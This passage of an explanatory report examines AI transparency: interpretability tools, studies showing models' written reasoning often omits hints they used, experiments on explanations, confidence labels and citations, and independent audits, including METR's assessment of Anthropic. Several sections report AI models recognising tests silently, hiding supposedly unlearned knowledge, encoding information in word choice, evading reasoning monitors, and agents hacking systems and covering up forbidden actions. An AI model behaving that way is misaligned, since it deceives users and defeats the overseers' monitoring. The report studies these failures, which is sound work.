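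Other new tools produce words instead of diagrams. The *Jacobian lens* lists concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described a more reliable version in *Circuits Updates* and warned readers to treat it like a preliminary result at a lab meeting. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that generates whole descriptions instead of lists of concepts. One copy of the model turns a list of activations into text, and a second copy rebuilds the activations from that text alone. The second copy can rebuild them more accurately when the text captures more of the information.

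These descriptions are attractive as explanations because a lay person could read them. But the training rewards only accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods. That caution seems right given the addition example, and a fluent sentence about a model's inner state needs as much checking as a diagram.

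### Reasoning that models write down

Many recent models write a *chain of thought*, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. People can read it without special tools, and it seems to show how the model reached its answer. It is useful only to the extent that it is faithful, meaning that it reflects the reasoning the model actually used.

Researchers can test faithfulness by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a remark that an expert favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint very probably caused the change, and an honest account of the reasoning should mention it. The measure is

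faithfulness = cases where the reasoning mentions the hint ÷ cases where the hint changed the answer

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions the hints they used to reach an answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not a sign of candour.

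Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. In those cases, the share in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. Almost half the time, models did not mention hints that invited them to agree with somebody. Such hints are common in ordinary use. Someone who tells a chatbot that their headache is surely just stress may get agreement, followed by medical reasons that had little to do with why the chatbot agreed.

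In a keyword count, Young found that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their reasoning passages but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers that followed. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint and suppress it. The answers may also omit it because they are short and rarely describe how they were reached. Either way, a user who reads only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

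These percentages depend partly on how mentions are classified. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases in earlier work, the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Small differences between models therefore mean little, and the newer DeepSeek model's high score is only suggestive evidence of progress since Chen's test. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model given the same prompt twice can produce different answers and different explanations, so a single run proves little about either.

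Planted hints are also artificial, but models reason unfaithfully without them too. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions on standard questions. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, with plausible reasons each time. At least one set of reasons cannot be what determined the answer. Models trained to reason at length did better, though not perfectly. Lindsey and colleagues traced one case of unfaithful reasoning inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their graph showed the model working backwards from a target answer to invent an intermediate result that would lead to it.

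*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a more favourable finding. It tested whether a model's explanations help other AI models predict its behaviour, comparing predictions made with and without the explanations. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. For example, a predictor that is right 70 times in 100 without an explanation would be right about 80 times with one. Results were broadly similar for reasoning passages and explanations written for users.

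These results are compatible because written reasoning can be good evidence of how a model generally behaves but poor evidence of why it gave one person a particular answer. Similarly, a doctor who never mentions that a sales representative recommended a drug may still explain prescriptions well enough for a colleague to predict most of them. But for a patient whose prescription depended on that recommendation, the explanation omits the deciding factor.

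Hint tests also miss some kinds of unfaithfulness. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three kinds. In the first, a model settles on an answer and justifies it afterwards, which hints can reveal. In the second, the model needs the extra text to compute its answer, but the words do not describe the computation. Researchers test for this by damaging the text and checking whether the answer gets worse in the way they would expect. In the third, the model hides information in its choice of words, so a paraphrase with the same meaning would lower its accuracy. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer reports a full set of these tests.

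The evidence on the newest models is mixed. On Anthropic's own measure, unfaithful reasoning persists but is becoming less common in its more powerful models. However, the written reasoning may cover less of a model's thinking, and it can be accurate while omitting most of how the model reached its answer. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind described the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than that of earlier models, though still legible. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down how.

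### What safety assessments gain from it

Two leading research teams no longer aim mainly for a complete account of how a model works. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Lindsey's update of 3 December 2026 describes a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

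Researchers can use interpretability to check whether a model represents its situation as a test. If it does, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where the model represented the situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. Researchers can also weaken such a representation and see whether behaviour gets worse. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites such work on an earlier Claude model, in which simply adjusting activations worked better than more complex methods.

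Interpretability also helps to explain incidents. Lindsey mentions AI systems attacking real people's computers and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents need to know what drove the model's decisions. Interpretability can also test developers' claims. Some developers try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge and then show that it fails questions on the subject. Shone and Dunlap examined neurons in such models and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Those methods would have looked successful if only the models' answers had been tested.

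Companies still depend heavily on models' written reasoning for day-to-day monitoring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading this reasoning can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs. Davies and Bearman recount that, after its AI agents were involved in a hacking incident at the company Hugging Face, OpenAI said such monitoring would probably have caught them if it had been running. Lindsey argues that monitoring models' activations directly is becoming more urgent as models write down less.

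None of this shows that a model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that if their methods found no problem, this would be only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of having a dangerous hidden goal, and an inspection would detect such a goal a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the inspection finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 16 per cent (0.15 ÷ 0.95). An inspection that detected 95 per cent of such goals would reduce it to about 1 per cent. Nobody has shown that present methods approach that rate for the goals people worry about most, partly because researchers can measure detection only on faults they already know about, such as those they have planted.

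### Whether experts could vouch for a model

The Vienna applicant will never read an attribution graph, but she might reasonably trust people who do, because the four tests require only that someone can assess the information.

For example, Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain in the upper right abdomen to Claude 3.5 Haiku, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt never mentioned the condition. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct disorder. An obstetrician could judge whether the original reasoning was medically sound and advise a hospital accordingly, but most patients could not make that judgement,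 even from a clear diagram.

Experts outside the companies can do some of this work. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes Anthropic's release of its method as free software, which anyone with the skill can apply to models whose weights are public. Developers have also given METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, access to internal models and their unedited reasoning under agreed terms. Lindsey sees a growing need for "legible public communication" about the causes of misbehaviour. A clear public account of a failure would give journalists and regulators something to question.

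Experts may see too little of a model to vouch for all of it. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their pre-eclampsia example, a textbook case, is not a reason to trust medical answers without a human expert. In a less clear-cut case, about a man with swollen ankles, they could not tell from the graph whether the model was comparing the two likely diagnoses. Outsiders also need the developer's permission to look inside the most capable models. Developers have some good reasons to restrict access, because rivals could use unedited reasoning to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman therefore propose giving access to qualified evaluators, governments and accredited researchers instead of publication.

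This objection is decisive against a general assurance of safety, but not necessarily against specific findings. An expert who reports that a model recognised its safety tests, or still has knowledge that was supposedly deleted, can support the claim with an experiment that others can repeat. Graphs that show no obvious problem are very little evidence that a model is safe. For now, interpretability gives the public better grounds for distrusting a model with a known fault than for trusting one with no known fault.

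It also matters which model the experts examine. The bank's chatbot may tell the applicant why she was refused, but a different system calculated her score. Researchers could trace every step in the chatbot and confirm that its written reasoning was entirely faithful without learning whether her credit score was wrong. Somebody would have to test the credit model itself to find that out, and the laboratories that study language models are not doing that for the bank's customers.

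## Do explanations help people judge an AI's answers?

A loan officer looking at a credit score, or a chatbot user asking about a headache, has only what is on the screen to judge by. That may include reasons, a confidence figure or links to sources. These extras are useful if they help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In most experiments, explanations have mainly made people accept more answers. The clearest exceptions are cases where people could check something for themselves.

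### Reasons without content

The best-known experiment on empty reasons took place at a photocopier. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, report how an experimenter asked 120 people at a New York university to let them use the machine first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person. These are the shares who agreed:

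| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour (15 or 16 people per group) | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour (24 or 25 people per group) | 24% | 24% | 42% |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a script of agreeing to a favour when given any reason, unless the favour takes some effort. Popular accounts often leave out the exception for effort. The evidence for the script itself is also shaky. *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) calculates that the 33-point gap between giving no reason and giving an empty one has a standard error of 14 points, and considers the data too noisy to be useful. Folkes's partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), did not reproduce the result. People in one of its studies were less willing to give way to someone who didn't want to wait than to someone who felt sick,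 so they were evidently listening to the reason.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested empty explanations in a mock nutrition app. Thirty people with a background in IT used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who dislikes salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, and ten saw empty ones, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten saw brief information about calories, nutritional values and how certain the system was.

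Two people in the group without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with nine in the group with empty explanations and all ten in the group with real ones. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did. Eight of those who read empty explanations felt they understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six of those who read real ones.

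Groups of ten are too small to do more than suggest an effect, and other experiments suggest the opposite. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to tell winning Eurovision songs from losing ones, and found that fewer users followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. One possible reason for the difference is that people can see when an explanation of a picture is bad, but find nothing to disagree with in "necessary for the algorithm".

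### Restoring trust in a grade

Kizilcec, in *How Much Information?* (2016), studied 103 learners on an online course who had graded their own essays and then received a grade from other learners, which an algorithm had adjusted. One group saw only the grade. A second also read that the algorithm corrected for harsh, lenient and unreliable graders. A third saw all this plus the original grades and the adjustments. Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 6, was as follows:

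| Information | Grade about as expected | Grade lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Grade, procedure and original grades | 3.89 | 2.77 |

An account of the procedure restored disappointed learners' trust, but further detail removed it again. Kizilcec recommends "not too little and not too much" transparency, which is sound advice for a designer who wants to be trusted but less clearly good for the learners. Everyone in the second group read the same account of the procedure, so it could not have helped them tell whether their own grade was fair. Only the original grades might have revealed a mistake, such as one very low mark among several high ones. Some learners may simply have found the numbers confusing. The study did not establish which grades were accurate, so nobody knows whether the loss of trust was deserved.

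### Seeing how a model works

If researchers know when an AI is wrong, they can directly test whether people can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants saw how much weight it gave each fact, while for others it was a black box. The predictions themselves were the same.

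One test case was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. In the first experiment, people who could see this figure corrected the mistake less than people who saw only the prediction, although the figure should have made the mistake easier to spot. The result was the same in a second experiment with prices closer to those in the rest of the country. On ordinary apartments, people would have done better on average by copying the model, but those who saw the workings of a simple model that used two facts followed it no more closely than those given a black-box model that used eight.

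The extra numbers probably distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants read a note saying the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. A bank could do both cheaply by having its officers form a view before they see the score and by flagging unusual applicants.

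In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested explanations of individual AI answers. About 100 people per group judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from the US law school admission test. An AI recommended an answer and stated its confidence. Some groups also saw an explanation, with key words highlighted in the reviews or a short written argument for the test questions.

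On beer reviews, the AI alone was right 84 per cent of the time and people alone 82 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, and those who also saw an explanation 88 per cent, which is not a significant difference. Although the average barely changed, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, on both beer reviews and law questions. A human wrote the explanations for the law questions, so clumsy machine explanations can't be the whole problem, and a well-written argument for a wrong answer may even be more dangerous than a clumsy one.

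### Chatbots that explain by default

The designers of those systems had to add explanations, but a language model usually writes one without being asked. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people in the United States read models' explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The exam and trivia questions were hard enough that most people had to rely on the explanation. Participants overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident in the answers even though the answers were no more accurate.

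The researchers then matched the wording of each explanation to the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. Explanations opened with doubtful language when that probability was low and confident language when it was high. People's estimates became more realistic, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models are old now, but the method needs only an internal probability that tracks accuracy reasonably well.

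In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues first watched 16 people answer three questions each with ChatGPT's help. People ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of 34 cases when it was right and in 9 of 13 when it was wrong. Their discrimination, the difference between these two rates, was 0.97 − 0.69 = 0.28. The team then ran a large experiment in which each participant saw eight answers, one for each combination of right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without sources.

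Explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, according to the review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). People relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or when the explanations contradicted themselves. In one study, for example, ChatGPT stated that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, but also that each had hosted twice, a contradiction readers can notice without knowing anything about the Olympics.

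A smaller study compares several kinds of explanation. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam, with answers by the model DeepSeek R1. Each of the five groups had 25 people. Everyone judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The groups did as follows:

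| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.06 |
| Summary of the model's written reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.15 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.16 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.21 |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.21 |

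In Palod and colleagues' study, every kind of explanation scored higher than the bare answer on helping people tell right answers from wrong ones, and the full reasoning scored as high as the two-sided arguments. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that only two-sided arguments helped. They don't firmly support any ranking either, because each group judged only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers. The standard error of the difference between two groups' scores is therefore roughly 0.10, and the largest difference in the table is 0.15. People did accept wrong answers least often when they saw two-sided arguments, which matters most when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

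A more recent experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), found a similar pattern. Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent, with no measurable drop in how often people overruled wrong advice. The paper warns against reading this as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. A drop could still have gone undetected.

### Feeling that one understands

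People often overestimate how well they understand a zip or a flush toilet, and they rate their understanding lower after trying to explain, step by step, how it works. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth* in 2002. An AI explanation may produce a similar illusion, because people can easily mistake following each sentence for understanding the system.

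Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants rated the one-sided argument helpful most often, in 83 per cent of responses. But a different model had written that argument after DeepSeek R1 answered, so it didn't record how R1 had reached its answer. Participants rated the full written reasoning helpful least often, in 56.5 per cent of responses. They judged 55.8 per cent of answers correctly when they found that reasoning helpful, and 66.7 per cent when they didn't. Unhelpful reasoning more often accompanied wrong answers, so people who became suspicious of an answer because the reasoning confused them were often right.

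To find out whether people understand a system, researchers have to make them use that understanding, by asking for a step-by-step account or a prediction of what the system will do next. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to predict the price a model would give, and those who saw the two-fact model with its weights came closest. A bank could similarly ask applicants who have read an explanation whether the model would accept someone with the same record and €200 more a month. If they do no better than applicants who read nothing, the explanation has given them only a feeling of understanding.

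People who can predict a model's output can't necessarily tell when it is wrong. In the apartment study, the people who predicted the model best were still poor at correcting its worst mistake. A person has to know something about apartments, as well as about the model, to recognize a wrong prediction.

### Confidence indicators

Confidence indicators had the widest gap between importance and availability of all the features in Smith and colleagues' survey of chatbot users. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested several designs on 5,151 Americans who use AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half the versions gave a wrong answer, and the wrong starting dose was five times the right one. Some screenshots showed high or low confidence, either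 as a label or as a percentage (85% or 30%). Others showed source icons or nothing extra.

People rated how accurate answers seemed on a five-point scale. Answers marked as high-confidence averaged 3.77 and low-confidence ones 3.62, so the indicators hardly changed people's ratings. Right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, so people could hardly tell them apart. High and low confidence appeared equally often on right and wrong answers, so the experiment can't show what an accurate indicator would achieve. It does suggest that many people would take little notice of one the first time they saw it.

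Interviews with eight users suggest why. Some took "confidence" to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it meant the share of the answer that was right, or how closely the answer followed its source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already double-checked the answer, so the user didn't need to. That user would see "85 per cent confident" as a reason to stop checking, although it means about one such answer in seven is wrong.

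Steyvers's team had more success with confidence expressed in words, perhaps because the wording matched the model's real uncertainty and participants saw many answers. Bo, Wan and Anderson tested three other ways to make people more careful. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* reports that all three reduced reliance on wrong answers in some settings but generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad. Some participants became more confident after a poor decision.

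### Citations

For a health question, chatbot users wanted sources more than any other addition. A citation helps a user catch a wrong answer only if the cited page contains the correct information and the user opens it and notices the conflict.

Warren and colleagues note that chatbots sometimes misrepresent or invent their sources, and one of their interviewees had followed links to websites that didn't exist. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026), whose author sells software for improving companies' visibility in AI search, cites research that found fluent answers often lack verifiable sources, and a finding by Li and Aral that citations can raise trust even when they are incorrect. Systems differ in how often their citations support their claims, so a user can't assume that a linked source supports the answer.

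People usually don't check the references in a chatbot's answers. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25 per cent of the time on every chatbot tested. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22 per cent for hovering and 12 per cent for clicking. Users were satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, about 95 per cent said they verified answers at least some of the time. Both findings can be true, since "some of the time" may mean one answer in ten.

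If 12 per cent of users opened the source behind a wrong answer and three-quarters of them noticed the problem, the citation would protect 9 per cent of users. It might only reassure the other 91 per cent. Users who open the source benefit more. In the small ChatGPT study, participants answered correctly despite a wrong answer from ChatGPT on 11 occasions, and they had checked sources on 7 of those.

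### When checking is cheap

The experiments make more sense if explanations help mainly when they make an answer easier to verify. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld develop this account in their paper *In Search of Verifiability*. Most people can't tell whether a chatbot is right that 8,633 is not a prime number, but if it adds that 8,633 is 89 × 97, they can check by multiplying. A longer essay on how the chatbot thinks about prime numbers might sound more impressive, but it wouldn't help the reader judge the answer.

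*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on data analysis, fits this account well. It tested citations that open a small window with the steps and results behind a chatbot's claim. Compared with no explanation, the citations made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect ones less accurate. They also exposed incorrect claims better than showing the program code did, presumably because the window was easier to read.

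The time needed to check a source also helps to explain why so few people click. If one answer in ten is wrong and acting on a wrong one wastes an hour, a check that catches every error saves six minutes on average, so it is worth doing only if it takes less time than that. A quoted sentence takes seconds to read, but checking a linked 40-page report may take longer than six minutes. Ignoring such a link is sensible for a trivial question but reckless for a drug dose, where an error could put someone in hospital.

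Making an AI's answers easier to check doesn't always change how much people rely on them. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that sets out the evidence for each claim in a chatbot's answers about research papers. The interface lowered people's stated trust but did not change how much they relied on the answers. Some answers also can't be verified when people need them. An explanation may let a loan officer confirm that an applicant's income figure is right, but not that the applicant will default next year.

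### Reasons as grounds for an appeal

Most participants in these experiments knew little about the subject of the answers they judged. Someone refused a loan knows more than the bank about her own life, so a reason can reveal to her an error that no loan officer could have spotted from the screen. Reasons can help her in this way whether or not they help the average user of a system tell right answers from wrong ones, but this depends on the stated reason reflecting how the system actually made the decision.

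Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them because it has mixed up their records with someone else's. If the bank gives no reasons, perhaps a tenth of each group appeals, 5 of the 50 and 95 of the other 950. If the refusal letter names the debt that counted against them, 35 of the 50 might recognise that it isn't theirs and appeal, while appeals from the others might fall to 60. Discrimination, measured as the difference between the two groups' appeal rates, then rises from 0 to 0.70 − 0.06 = 0.64.

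A reassuring paragraph about the fairness of the procedure could instead halve appeals in both groups. The bank would then receive fewer complaints and might report that its explanations had improved customers' trust, while fewer of the 50 would get the mistake in their case corrected. Kizilcec's disappointed learners regained their trust after reading such a paragraph, but the study did not record whether they would have contested a wrong grade.

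## Checks made on the public's behalf

If her refusal letter lists somebody else's debt, the Vienna applicant has grounds for an appeal, but she can't test how the credit model treats thousands of other people. A chatbot user can't repeat the tests in a system card either. On most questions about an AI system, lay people are justified in trusting it only if someone else has examined it and they have good reason to rely on that person.

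Lift passengers rely on an inspector who can get into the shaft, knows what a worn cable looks like, has nothing to gain from passing the lift, records the true result and can have the lift shut down. Someone who audits an AI system needs the same five things: access, competence, independence, honest reporting and the ability to trigger consequences. A company can say on its website that its system was "independently audited" even if one of these is missing.

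| What is missing | What might happen at the bank |
|---|---|
| Access | The bank chooses 200 files for the auditor, all of them loans it granted |
| Competence | The auditor confirms that the paperwork is complete but can't tell whether the model's errors are unusual |
| Independence | The auditor wants next year's contract and gives the bank the benefit of every doubt |
| Honest reporting | The auditor finds that the model misreads self-employed people's tax returns, and the bank deletes the passage |
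| Consequences | The auditor publishes the fault and the bank carries on as before |

If each of the five links held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59 per cent of the time. In practice the failures probably tend to happen together, since a bank that can choose a friendly auditor can often also choose what the auditor sees.

### Public demand for laws and regulators

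British surveys suggest that people want outside control of AI at least as much as they want information about it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), which draws on its survey with the Alan Turing Institute, reports that laws and regulation would make 72 per cent of respondents more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent in 2022/23. The figure was 65 per cent for procedures for appealing decisions and 61 per cent for more information about how AI contributed to a decision. The survey also found that 88 per cent thought it important that the government or regulators be able to stop the use of a product that poses a risk of serious harm. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's polling from late 2025, 89 per cent supported an independent regulator.

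Respondents gave up nothing by answering this way, and feeling comfortable is different from having good reason to trust. A law that nobody enforces might comfort people as much as one that works. Still, more than 75 per cent wanted the government or independent regulators, rather than private companies alone, to oversee AI safety. The Alan Turing Institute reports that 58 per cent thought both an independent regulator and AI companies should be responsible for safe use. People aged 18 to 44 leaned towards company responsibility and those over 55 towards regulators.

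Some politicians share these doubts about companies. In September 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to give evidence. It may ask whether companies should decide for themselves if their models are powerful enough to need independent safety testing (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026).

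### Audits and inspections required by law

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of leading AI developers. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 7 July 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers of the most advanced models must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance each year if they earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins. But the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York require safety frameworks but not independent compliance audits, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

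The Act has a provision on each of the five links. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the auditor must be independent, have appropriate experience and have access to all necessary materials, but must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* also lists requirements to report, keep and publish audit results. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a developer that only just qualifies, and trivial for the largest companies.

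Two weaknesses remain. The developer hires the auditor, so it may not rehire a strict one. The audit also covers only compliance with the Act's framework requirements, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes them. The developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days. An auditor can therefore confirm that a company followed its framework without judging whether the framework is adequate.

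DLA Piper describes a bipartisan discussion draft in the US Congress, the Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license and oversee the organisations that audit AI developers. Virginia has told its officials to study whether a similar system is feasible.

The EU relies more on public inspectors. Article 74 of the AI Act gives national authorities full access to the documentation and data sets behind high-risk systems where their work requires it, and access to the source code under stricter conditions. The rules for credit scoring and other listed uses apply from 2 December 2027. For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, Article 92 lets the European Commission carry out evaluations itself or appoint independent experts. A company can't withdraw this access when it dislikes the findings. Still, an authority that has a right to the source code but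 no staff who understand it has only the first of the five links.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR assessed Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 at the company's invitation, not under any such law. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The company therefore gives outside evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions.

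METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the increase came from using AI in the research. This matters for safety because a company that develops models faster may have less time to find the faults in one before it starts using the next. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), they saw results for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to those models.

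METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence is an index combining many benchmarks, on which progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. It gave little weight to the average estimate from informal polls of Anthropic's staff, who said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

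The evaluators also disagreed with part of what Anthropic had told the public. In its August risk report, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. METR had also read the private version. Brinsa reports that in it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was consistent with 1.97, but someone who read only that statement would hardly have guessed that the estimate was so close to two.

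In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed, so it did not concede METR's point about the July models.

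METR had been harsher about an earlier report, finding in May that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its claim that one kind of catastrophic risk was very low (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no", a mistake no ordinary reader would have caught. METR still accepted the conclusion because other evidence had since appeared.

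### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's text. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company used that right to redact most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the material was confidential and could help its competitors develop AI faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it had kept the right to tell readers that redactions existed and whether findings depended on them. It published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the missing items.

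The company's reason has some merit, because publishing the redacted pages could worsen the problem METR was measuring if they explain how to develop AI faster. But the same rule also protects Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a given redaction serves. Anthropic decided for itself what to withhold, whereas in the Austrian credit case an authority or court had to decide which trade secrets the customer could see.

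British MPs have tried to see the evidence. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused to give a parliamentary committee the unredacted text, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair replied the same day that a reason not to publish something doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December (Byrne 2026, under the same title). That argument seems right if the committee can keep the text confidential and has advisers who understand it. Byrne also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

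### What a lay reader can conclude

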